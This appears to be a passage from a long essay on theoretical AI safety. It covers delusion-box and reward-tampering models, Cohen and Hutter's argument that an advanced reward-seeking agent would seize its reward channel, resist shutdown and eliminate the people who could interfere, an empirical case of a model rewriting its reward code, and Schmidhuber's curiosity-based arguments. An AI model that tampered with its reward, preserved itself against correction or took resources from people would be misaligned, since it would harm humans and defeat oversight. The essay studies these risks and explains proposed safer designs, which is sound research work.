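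Other researchers have kept working on a more modest kind of proof. In 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed that developers combine a mathematical model of the world with a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and use a verifier to check that an AI's actions meet the specification within the model. This applies the idea of the greenhouse limiter on a much larger scale. Nobody has to prove how powerful the AI is, so Legg's theorems don't rule it out. The model is the hard part, because a few equations describe a greenhouse well enough, but nobody has a model of the world that could show whether a piece of advice or a new molecule will end up harming people.

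Theorists have also continued to find limits. In a 2025 proof, a system is called safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume it is safe. Under these definitions, a safe and trusted system can't match people at everything. Imagine a program that asks the system whether the program itself will ever stop. If the system answers "yes", the program runs forever, and if it answers "no" or "don't know", the program stops. Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so a safe system has to answer "don't know". Anyone who trusts the system can work this out and conclude that the program stops, which the system itself can't do.

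The proof uses Legg's method from 2006, but the machine has to answer whether a program stops instead of predicting the next bit. It shows that a perfectly truthful machine will fail on questions built around its own answers, which is a minor limitation for a machine that designs vaccines. The researchers note that real systems could rely on less strict definitions of safety and trust. As of October 2026, no developer has published a proof that a leading AI model is safe in the sense used in the Friendly AI programme. Developers rely mainly on testing their models, the experimental approach that Legg expected, but a test can find only the dangers that somebody thinks to look for.

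## What the theory says a reward-seeking agent would do

A theorist can work out what an ideal agent would do before anyone builds one. AIXI suits this work because its formula specifies exactly what the agent maximises. Hutter has made few public forecasts, but for more than a decade his students and coauthors have used his theory to ask what such an agent would do if it could reach the source of its own reward. They mostly concluded that it would take control of the reward and, if it were powerful enough, stop people from taking it back.

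Hutter himself mentioned in 2003 that an agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. According to the entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky similarly argued that AIXI's users might try to train it through its reward channel, but AIXI would find ways to control the channel.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned this worry into a model. Mark Ring worked at IDSIA and Laurent Orseau at a research institute in Paris. Their agent plans like AIXI, with unlimited computing power, but a device they call the delusion box sits between the world and its senses. At each step $t$ the agent can give the box a program $d$, so that

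$$o_t = d(o^{e}_t),$$

where $o^{e}_t$ is what the world sends and $o_t$ is what the agent receives. At first $d$ changes nothing. The box stands for anything that lets a machine alter its own input, such as access to the hardware that hands out its reward.

Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. The agents differ mainly in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
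|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about the world as it can | Not consistently |

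For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and $\bar r$ the reward per step it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would earn full reward in a world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

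An agent that expects half the maximum reward will use the box once it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If it expects 90 per cent of the maximum, it needs to be 91 per cent sure. Doing well at the task makes the agent slower to cheat, but it will still cheat eventually, because Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

The goal-seeking agent would use the box even at a much lower probability that it works, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If the real goal takes 20 steps and the box can fake it in 10, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the box works is enough. The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because the box can show only what the agent has programmed it to show.

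Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the delusion box. The machine's proofs concern expected utility, and if the utility is a sum of rewards, faking the rewards increases it.

They compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still think clearly. It only has to overwrite its reward signal, so it still sees everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace whole observations, and the resulting blindness to the world would make them easier to deal with.

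### An agent that can die

An agent with nothing to fear could sit and enjoy its fake reward forever. Ring and Orseau therefore put the agent's code inside the world, where other things can rewrite it. In their simplest case, the code can be only the original agent or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to deliver zero. The original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as it remains itself, and loses the reward once something turns it into the simpleton. Therefore

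$$r_t = 1 \iff \text{the agent's code is unchanged}.$$

That is also the utility function of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The task the designers had in mind no longer affects what the agent does. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment".

They call their results statements and arguments because they could not prove all of them as theorems. The equivalence with a survival agent covers only this special case, and they don't mention people as a threat to the agent. They concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for AGI, although a machine that experiments on everything has dangers of its own.

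### The box and the camera

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent cares about the reward signal. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (AI Magazine, 2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne gave a reason it would come to do so. Cohen, the lead author, was a doctoral student at Oxford with Osborne. He explained the argument at length in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

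The argument starts by granting the designers something they could never have. Suppose that a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. Nobody has to define goodness or worry about mistakes in measuring it. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect that reward, and it can explain its past rewards in at least two ways:

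- the reward is the number on the box;
- the reward is the number the camera sees.

Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, but "box hypothesis" and "camera hypothesis" are easier to remember. The designers want the agent to believe the box hypothesis. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, though, the two numbers are always equal, so both hypotheses predict every reward perfectly. By Bayes' rule,

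$$\frac{P(\text{camera}\mid\text{rewards so far})}{P(\text{box}\mid\text{rewards so far})}=\frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})}.$$

Ordinary experience never changes the odds between the box and camera hypotheses. If the agent uses Solomonoff's weights and the camera hypothesis takes ten more bits to write down, the box hypothesis is 1,024 times as likely before the first reward and remains so after a billion rewards.

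The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. It receives a reward of 1, because its reward comes through the camera and not directly from the box. The box hypothesis predicted 0.6, so the agent discards it.

One of the interviewers suggested running this experiment during training and telling the agent that the reward from the paper doesn't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some way to tell it, such as a button. The agent could then believe that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, which also fits all the data. He added that enough such tricks might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and he wanted people to look into that.

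Many warnings about AI concern badly chosen goals, such as one that leads a boat in a video game to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for such cases because it implies that a more careful specification would have prevented them. In his magic box example, the problem arises because the number has to reach the agent through some physical device, even though the box itself has no error.

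### Six assumptions

The argument applies only to very advanced agents, and Cohen listed six assumptions behind it.

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of finding something out.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
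5. It has some available course of action that would give it control of its reward against all opposition.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

Whether the agent bothers with the experiment depends on how the second, third and fourth assumptions combine. Suppose that it earns 0.7 per step, could earn 1 by exploiting the camera, and would lose one unit of reward by running the test (all invented figures). If the box hypothesis is 1,024 times as likely, the test pays when the number of steps left, $N$, satisfies

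$$\frac{0.3\,N}{1025} > 1,$$

or once there are about 3,400 steps to go. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would never bother. If the camera hypothesis took 30 more bits instead of ten, the agent would need 3.6 billion steps, or 113 years at one reward per second.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the third assumption, and Cohen gave an example where it fails. A chess program can explain its rewards by the rule that it gets one for winning. The rival explanation is vastly more complicated because it has to include a planet with a computer that is running the chess game and could be interfered with, so the program would ignore it. But an agent that works in the real world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis adds only a few bits. The argument is thus much more worrying for a general-purpose assistant than for a game-playing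 program.

### From a piece of paper to a catastrophe

An agent that believes the camera hypothesis would try to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. If it only taped the paper to the lens, its owners would notice and switch it off, ending the rewards. A plan that also prevents them from interfering has a higher expected reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a human smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

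Getting rid of the owners isn't the end of the matter, since an asteroid could still destroy the camera. Suppose the agent has secured full reward for the next million years with a one in a million chance of losing everything, and more energy would cut that chance to one in ten million. The improvement is worth

$$(10^{-6}-10^{-7})\times 10^6 \text{ years} = 0.9 \text{ years}$$

of full reward. Nothing in the agent's goal counts the energy as a cost, so it makes the improvement and looks for the next one. People need some of the same energy to grow food. By the sixth assumption, they lose the competition for it.

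In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". Their conclusion doesn't depend on the agent hating anyone or on its owners giving it a foolish goal.

The interviewers suggested several ways this outcome might be avoided. One was that the agent might find it easier to edit its own memory so that it always registered full reward. Cohen answered that it would still have to stop people from repairing the memory, so the result would be the same. Another was that other advanced machines could guard the agent. Cohen replied that if those machines also sought reward, the agent could offer them full reward forever in exchange for standing aside, and he saw no reason why they would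 refuse. He may be dismissing the idea too quickly, since the guards would need a reason to trust the offer.

The fifth assumption is the hardest to judge. Interviewers pointed out that powerful groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that a takeover is hard, but he thinks an agent with enough possible actions probably has a way to do it. AIXI would find such a plan if one existed, but universal AI can't settle whether one does, because that depends on armies, power stations and data centres, which do not appear in the theory.

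Cohen also doubted that the argument would apply to moderately advanced agents, because they would expect to be shut down if they misbehaved. But an agent that behaves well only for that reason may stop doing so as it gets stronger, and tests on the weaker version would not reveal this.

### Do trained systems seek reward?

The most important objection is that real systems may not pursue reward at all. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued this in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In training, a program uses reward to decide how to adjust a neural network, but the network may never represent the reward or pursue it. One interviewer compared this to dog breeding. If a breeder picks the best of ten puppies in each litter, the dogs become good at the task without learning that there was a competition.

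Cohen replied with the example of an agent that has to play a long series of unfamiliar video games. To succeed, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do in each game. That observation reaches the agent through a physical process, which the agent can interfere with whether or not anyone calls the score a reward. Cohen also found it hard to believe that a machine could become far better than any person at collecting reward without trying to collect it.

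Cohen thinks part of the dispute is about words. Where a critic says that a chess program just wants to win, Cohen says it has an enormous bias towards the hypothesis that winning brings reward. Both descriptions mean that the third assumption fails. The rest of the dispute is about which biases training produces, which is a factual question.

His video game reply works best for agents that keep learning from feedback while they act. A language model whose developers fix its weights before release gets no more reward from the training process. It might still take a user's remarks as evidence of its goal, and Cohen suggested that an assistant looking for phrases such as "perfect, that's great" could try to tamper with its microphone. But a network may also have learned goals that merely correlated with reward during training, and we can't work out which ones from AIXI's formula. Turner's objection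 therefore limits how many systems the argument covers, but the others could still be unsafe, since nobody chose their goals either.

Human evolution seems to support Turner. Natural selection rewards people for leaving descendants, but most people don't think about their lives in those terms. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can only select on what has actually happened. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have shaped how people respond to them, whereas a training program with a good model of the world could test a policy on imagined sperm banks in advance. This is a reasonable prediction about future algorithms, though Cohen admitted that poor selection could produce something that doesn't maximise reward in any meaningful sense.

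There is some evidence from trained models. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. When they then gave the model access to its own reward code, it rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials.

### Safer designs

Cohen hoped that researchers would build agents that violate his assumptions. He and Hutter had already designed some, and each gives up something useful.

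Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter removed the agent's reason to care about the outside world in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). A human operator sits in a sealed room with a computer, asks the agent questions and rewards good answers. The agent cares only about rewards from the current episode, which ends before the door opens. Taking over the world would bring it no reward, because any reward would come too late. It can still learn from all earlier episodes. The paper proves that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1,

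$$V^{\text{agent}}_i \;\ge\; V^{\text{human}}_i - \varepsilon$$

in all but finitely many episodes $i$, where the two values are the rewards expected from the agent's choices and from a human mentor's. Cohen announced the result in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* as an algorithm that is human-level intelligent and benign in the limit, given four assumptions.

The proof holds only "in the limit" and doesn't establish how many episodes will go wrong first. The room also limits the agent's usefulness, because it can contribute only what the operator understands. The agent might manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, which Cohen thought would be bad but not disastrous, since the damage would be limited to one person's brain. The time limit also needs care, because an agent seeking reward for the next hour might find that it can break the clock in an hour and a half.

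Cohen and Hutter drop the assumption that an agent will experiment freely. Their pessimistic agent considers all the reasonably plausible hypotheses about the world and judges each action by the worst of them. Suppose it has three hypotheses, with these invented figures for expected reward.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Familiar action | Novel action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.7 | 1 |
| B | 9% | 0.7 | 1 |
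| C | 1% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.699 | 0.99 |
| Worst case | | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary agent goes by the average and tries the novel action, while the pessimistic agent does what has worked before. But if its designers let it ignore hypotheses as unlikely as C, the pessimistic agent also tries the novel action, so the protection depends on how pessimistic they make it. Cohen and Hutter proved that if designers make the agent pessimistic enough, the probability that it avoids causing unprecedented events can be as close to 1 as they like. The agent asks a mentor for help less and less often, and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. However, it would also tend to avoid unprecedented events that are good, such as curing a disease. When the interview began, Cohen was trying to build a practical version and said that "something's not working".

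Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a different agent, which predicts the future as usual but judges it by its present reward function, much as a Gödel machine judges a new utility function by the old one. It would therefore reject a rewrite that gave it maximum reward for doing nothing, but it may also resist its owners when they try to correct a mistake in its reward function. Everitt and his coauthors also describe a version that plans as if its reward function will never change. This version has no reason to defend the function, but it may start projects that it later abandons.

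Judging outcomes by the present reward function doesn't protect an agent from a delusion box, which leaves the function unchanged but falsifies its input. To prevent this, the agent has to be rewarded for what it believes about the world rather than for what its sensors report. Bill Hibbard proposed something similar, and he admits in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the agent then needs an accurate model of its environment. He argues that agents with bad models have simpler problems anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

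Developers of language models already use a different safeguard, which Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell examined in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They first train a model to imitate human writing, then train it for reward while penalising it for moving too far from the imitator. If the imitator gives a course of action probability $2^{-k}$, the penalty for taking it with certainty is $k$ bits. In an unfamiliar situation, it is uncertain what a person would do, so a cautious imitator gives every simple pattern of behaviour some probability. If a pattern takes 100 bits to describe, the total penalty for following it is roughly 100 bits, even over a million steps. The penalty per step is then almost nothing, so the safeguard is weakest in new situations, where people need it most. The paper proves this for idealised imitators and finds only suggestive evidence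 in a real language model. Ebtekar and Cohen continued the research on cautious agents in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026).

### Giving AIXI other values

Wyeth and Hutter write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. They therefore generalise AIXI so that, instead of reward, it can maximise almost any continuous utility function a designer chooses over the whole history of actions and observations. They prove that an optimal policy exists for this agent.

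They then have to decide what a history is worth if it breaks off. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing output at some point, and one can read this as a chance that the agent dies. In one of their examples, action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2 but has an even chance of ending everything before the payment arrives. With rewards at step $t$ discounted by $2^{-t}$, always choosing action 1 is worth

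$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} = 1, \qquad\text{and always choosing action 2 is worth}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac23 .$$

The agent plays safe partly because death counts as zero reward from then on. If the designer added a bonus of more than $\tfrac13$ for a history that ends, always choosing action 2 would become the better policy. Earlier work that Wyeth and Hutter cite found that agents whose rewards are all negative become suicidal, since zero is then the best they can get. So the survival instinct that Ring and Orseau found depends on the values someone assigned to staying alive and being dead, and isn't part of intelligence itself.

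Wyeth and Hutter offer another reading, in which a program that stops gives no information about what happens next. The agent then assumes the worst possible continuation. For ordinary rewards, this gives AIXI's usual values, because zero is already the worst case.

None of this solves the delusion box problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also had no reward signal, but its utility depended on its observations, so it faked them. A designer who uses Wyeth and Hutter's method still has to find a utility function that fake observations can't satisfy.

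Results about AIXI are also hard to apply to real machines, because AIXI is uncomputable but can model only computable worlds, so it can't model itself as part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also by Wyeth and Hutter, examines the failures that follow from this. Genewein and colleagues point to a newer extension of the theory in which agents can reason about worlds that contain other agents like themselves. The problem affects the 2022 argument less, because that argument relies on six assumptions about an agent's behaviour and not on AIXI's formula.

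### What Hutter himself says

In 2012 Hutter declined to discuss whether a singularity was desirable. The 2019 paper on the unambitious agent says that a machine smarter than us in every domain and indifferent to our concerns would threaten humanity's existence. In 2022 Hutter and Cohen suggested in The Conversation that governments could outlaw far-sighted agents that use a lot of computing power and act among people. They also warned armies that nobody could aim such an agent at an enemy. Unlike his 2005 book on the same theory, Hutter's 2024 textbook with David Quarel and Elliot Catt has a chapter on safety.

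The 2022 argument is also hard to reconcile with one of Hutter's earlier suggestions. In 2012 he expected people to lose control because many machines would compete for computing power, and he thought a world with a single mind might be more peaceful. The agent in the 2022 paper is a single mind, and it leaves people no energy to live on. Hutter could reply that his peaceful mind would have some other goal, but then the peace would depend on that goal rather than on there being only one mind.

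In each of these claims, Hutter describes what would happen if somebody built a certain kind of agent, but he gives no probability that anyone will. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, stressed how uncertain the path to superintelligence is and left the question of how people would thrive alongside it outside the scope of their paper. They did note that building a highly cooperative superintelligence would probably take deep thought and careful training. They also pointed out that Legg and Hutter's measure includes cooperative tasks, so a high score doesn't imply an agent that ignores everyone else. That is true, but an agent that is good at cooperating can still stop when cooperating no longer increases its reward.

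Hutter can still be called agnostic about when superintelligent machines will arrive and what they will be like, but no longer about one kind, the far-sighted reward maximiser that his own theory describes. Cohen goes further than Hutter has in print. He told Hear This Idea that he considers the catastrophe likely in practice.

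## Whether superintelligent machines would ignore people

Cohen and Hutter argue that a reward-seeking agent would never lose interest in people, because they could always switch it off. Schmidhuber expects the cleverest machines to be more like scientists, rewarded for finding out how the world works. He thinks they will study people, lose interest and leave for space, and he has told interviewers for years that this is why he isn't afraid of them.

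### How artificial curiosity works

Schmidhuber has built curious programs since 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, reduced the idea to four steps.

1. The agent stores everything it has ever done and observed.
2. It spends some of its computing time looking for regularities that let it store the same record in fewer bits.
3. Each time it finds one, it gives itself a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
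4. A learning algorithm picks the actions that it expects to bring the most reward, including this curiosity reward.

If the agent needed $C_{\text{old}}(h)$ bits to store its record $h$ before an improvement and needs $C_{\text{new}}(h)$ afterwards, the curiosity reward is

$$r = C_{\text{old}}(h) - C_{\text{new}}(h).$$

Schmidhuber gives Newton's law of gravity as an example of a large saving in bits, because one short formula replaces long records of falling apples. Einstein's theory saved some more bits by explaining observations that didn't fit Newton's law.

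In an invented example, an agent has taken 1,000 readings from each of three lamps, writing 1 for on and 0 for off. One lamp is always off, which the agent already knows. Another goes on or off at random. The third repeats a pattern of 50 readings in which every other one is off. On the first day the agent notices that every other reading from the third lamp is off, and on the second it notices that the whole pattern repeats.

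| Lamp | Bits at the start | After day 1 | After day 2 | After day 3 | Daily rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Repeating pattern | 1,000 | 520 | 70 | 70 | 480, 450, 0 |

The random lamp is as boring as the dark one, since the agent can't learn to predict it any better. The patterned lamp gives a large reward for two days and then none. Schmidhuber's first version, in 1990, rewarded the agent for prediction errors, so it could have watched the random lamp forever. A year later he began rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead. In a variant from 1995, the reward measures how far a new observation shifts the agent's probabilities.

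In 2008 Schmidhuber argued that curiosity is useful mainly because it helps with other tasks, since an agent that understands its world should find solutions faster. He acknowledged that this ignored the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

### The case for indifference

Schmidhuber expects superintelligent machines to leave people alone, partly because of this work and partly because of comparisons with animals. The argument below combines what he said in several interviews.

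1. Beings take most interest in others like themselves, because they share goals with them and can cooperate or compete.
2. Superintelligent machines will therefore be interested mainly in one another.
3. Nearly all the matter and energy they could use is in space.
4. They will go there, and will have little to do with people.
5. Being cleverer than another species is no reason to kill it.

Schmidhuber said in BCG's 2017 interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that politicians are mostly interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He told The Hindu the same year that you should fear somebody when you share a goal and have to fight over it, which is why man's worst enemy is another man. He said in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* that most resources lie outside "this thin biosphere".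 In 2018 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, that the rest of the solar system gets two billion times more solar energy than Earth. That is about right, since Earth catches roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

The claim that like is interested in like doesn't follow from Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, which bases reward on bits saved, not on similarity. In the 2008 paper, he does use similarity to explain beauty, suggesting that people like faces resembling their own because a brain that sees its own face every day needs few extra bits to store a similar one. But he says a beautiful thing is interesting only while there is something left to learn from it, and by that standard a machine would find an exact copy of itself very uninteresting.

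Schmidhuber told the Lex Fridman Podcast that other superintelligences would be the "most interesting sources of information". They might hold a machine's interest because they kept inventing things it hadn't seen before, which fits the theory better than the frog example does. But people invent things too, so the argument depends on how quickly a machine could learn to predict us.

His more recent statements are broadly similar. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, told an audience that the near future would centre on humans, but that machines with their own goals would eventually spread into space, where people couldn't follow. When asked whether we might lose control of AI, he said he didn't have "exactly a reassuring message" but saw little reason to worry, and was much more worried about hydrogen bombs.

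According to the summary of a 2025 podcast episode, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, Schmidhuber also argues that superintelligent AI scientists will be motivated to protect life. This is the show's wording, not his. If the summary is accurate, he now gives the machines a reason to look after people.

### Fascination, then boredom

In the interview with The Hindu, Schmidhuber said both that the machines would be "super interested" in people and that they would have very little to do with us. These statements are consistent because he was describing different times. He explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the machines will be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, but "once they understand it, they lose interest". The curiosity reward predicts this order, because people are like the patterned lamp, which yielded a reward of 480 bits, then 450,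 then nothing.

Schmidhuber went on to say that, at least in the long run, there seemed to be "some sort of protection through lack of interest". That would not protect people while the machines were still interested in them. A biologist who finds mice fascinating may infect and dissect thousands of them. An agent that maximised only saved bits would choose an experiment that killed a village over a harmless one if it expected to learn slightly more. Depending on what it wanted to find out, it might instead leave us undisturbed, as an ornithologist does with a colony she hopes to watch for twenty years.

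A bored machine poses a different problem because it has already stored everything it observed and can predict us well, so living people have little more to teach it. Its motive to protect life would weaken as its knowledge grew. Schmidhuber said in 2024 that future AI scientists would be very interested in how they emerged from human civilisation, but they could satisfy that interest from records, as historians of ancient Rome do.

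### An agent that tries everything

Hutter has helped to prove that one kind of thorough curiosity is dangerous, at least to the curious agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, considered agents that eventually do as well as possible in every computable environment. For such an agent $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, with probability 1,

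$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big] = 0 ,$$

where $V^{\pi}_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the reward the agent can expect after its history so far, and $V^{*}_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the most that any agent could expect from the same position. This is quite a lenient standard. An agent that has fallen into a pit only has to do as well as anyone could at the bottom of the pit.

Even so, it forces the agent to try everything again and again. Suppose an agent has pressed a red button 50 times with bad results and decides never to press it again. Some computable world looks the same up to that point, but there the 51st press brings maximal reward forever. If the agent were in that world, it would miss that reward forever. It therefore has to press again, and if the 51st press fails, the same reasoning applies to the 52nd.

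Now suppose that each press has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of causing some event. The probability that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ presses is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

If each press has a one in a thousand chance of causing an event, the chance that it still hasn't happened is 37 per cent after 1,000 presses and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. They assume that the real world doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such reward could stop exploring. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that only have to do well on average over time.

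They mean the agent's own destruction, and they call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring that event about. But the theorem also applies to human extinction, since that is an event too. The agent's emigration to space would make extinction inaccessible only if the agent could never come back, or if people had become too well protected for it to harm them.

Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. One of the three coauthors remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

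The theorem may not apply to Schmidhuber's machine, because it explores less thoroughly. Nobody has proved that it would do well in every computable world, and it stops pursuing things that seem to take too much effort to learn. But exploring less over time isn't enough to avoid the theorem. Two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, BayesExp and Inq, choose their experiments by how much they expect to learn, a measure very close to Schmidhuber's 1995 reward. Their exploration declines as the information runs out, yet they still try everything infinitely often.

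AIXI can stop exploring. In a simplified example from the same paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives nothing until some hidden date and 1 at every step after it, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the risky action once is worth 0.59 on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so it takes the safe action from then on. This caution comes from the agent's estimate of its own reward, so it would protect people only if harming them lowered that reward.

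Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it eventually performs as well as the mentor and needs less help over time. The designers still need a mentor who won't cause the disaster they fear.

Schmidhuber would probably see this as a handicap. He told an audience in 2024 that AIs that aren't free to set their own goals won't become as smart as those that are. If he is right, machines that explore most safely will fall behind those that invent their own experiments.

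### What happened to the ants

Schmidhuber told BCG that we don't kill ants just because we are smarter, and that all the ants still weigh about as much as all the people. Bert Hölldobler, who studied ants with Edward O. Wilson at Harvard, also said on Ask A Biologist that the two weights were almost the same.

All the world's ants together probably weigh less than all its people. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, combined data from all continents and estimated that there are 20 quadrillion ants, containing 12 million tonnes of carbon, a fifth as much as humans contain. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, independently estimated the dry weight of insects and similar animals in the soil at about 200 million tonnes, of which ants make up about a tenth.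 Roughly half of dry weight is carbon, so by this estimate ants contain about 10 million tonnes of carbon.

Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, say the census is almost certainly too low, because researchers have counted ants in the leaf litter much better than those in the soil and the treetops. Another survey they cite found about 1,000 ants per square metre of tropical forest, compared with 28 to 58 in the census. Earlier estimates of the world total ran from 5 to 100 million tonnes of carbon, and at the top of that range ants would outweigh people. But ants would have to weigh five times the census figure to match us. Schmidhuber's claim about their numbers is better supported, since there are about 2.5 million ants for every person.

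Even if he had the weight right, it would be weak evidence that people are safe. Ants are tiny, and many can live in places we hardly use. Larger animals have done worse beside us. By the census, all wild birds and mammals together weigh less than the ants, and so less than a fifth as much as people. People harm ants too. Fayle and Klimes note that forests generally have more ants than plantations do, and that people have modified 55 per cent of ice-free land. A planter who clears a rainforest for oil palms can harm ants without any hostility towards them.

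Ants as a whole survive all this because they have nests almost everywhere. A builder who pours concrete over one nest kills every ant in it, but the other nests survive. Humanity lives on a single planet, so in this respect we are more like one nest than like all the world's ants.

Like Cohen and Hutter's reward-seeking agent, a machine with no interest in people wouldn't treat our deaths as a reason to avoid an action. Nate Soares of MIRI said on Clearer Thinking that very smart machines would rearrange the world for their own purposes and "we die as a side effect".

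Schmidhuber's rule that only those who share your goals are dangerous also offers little reassurance. The builder and the ants have entirely different goals, but they need the same ground. Schmidhuber told Deutsche Telekom that robots get hungry too and have to secure their battery supply. People and machines therefore share at least one need, and in his answer to Kruel he expected machines to compete for physical resources.

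### The resources nearest to hand

A machine has to start on Earth, even though space has far more energy, because the power stations, mines, chip factories and rocket sites are all here. Whoever controls more of them can build faster.

If machines doubled their energy supply every year, starting from a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, they would need about 41 years to match the Sun's whole output. Starting from a tenth, they would need between 34 and 35 years. Starting with a hundred times as much sunlight would therefore save them less than seven years, but even perfect solar panels would have to cover about a third of all land, including a great deal of farmland, to collect that tenth.

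Schmidhuber expects machines to have rivals. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described an ecology of trillions of different AIs competing with one another. If two of them double their energy at the same rate and one starts with a hundred times as much, it will keep that hundredfold lead for as long as both keep growing. Competition therefore gives machines a strong reason to hurry and use Earth first, even if nearly everything they will ever own is somewhere else. A patient machine with no rivals might not care about seven years, since the stars will burn for billions.

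### The best case for Schmidhuber

Once the machines have expanded into space, though, the same numbers support Schmidhuber's view. If they surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they would lose one part in 2.2 billion of their energy by leaving a gap wide enough to light Earth. To leave that gap, they would only have to value living people slightly more than the lost energy.

Curiosity could be such a motive. A machine can't be certain that it has learned everything it could from people, and it can't study a civilisation again after destroying it. People also keep producing new music, jokes and quarrels, so the supply of learnable patterns might never run out. Preserving us would take almost none of the machines' resources. This is a stronger argument than the one about frogs and ants, but it reverses Schmidhuber's idea of protection through lack of interest, because people would be safe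 only if the machines stayed a little interested in them.

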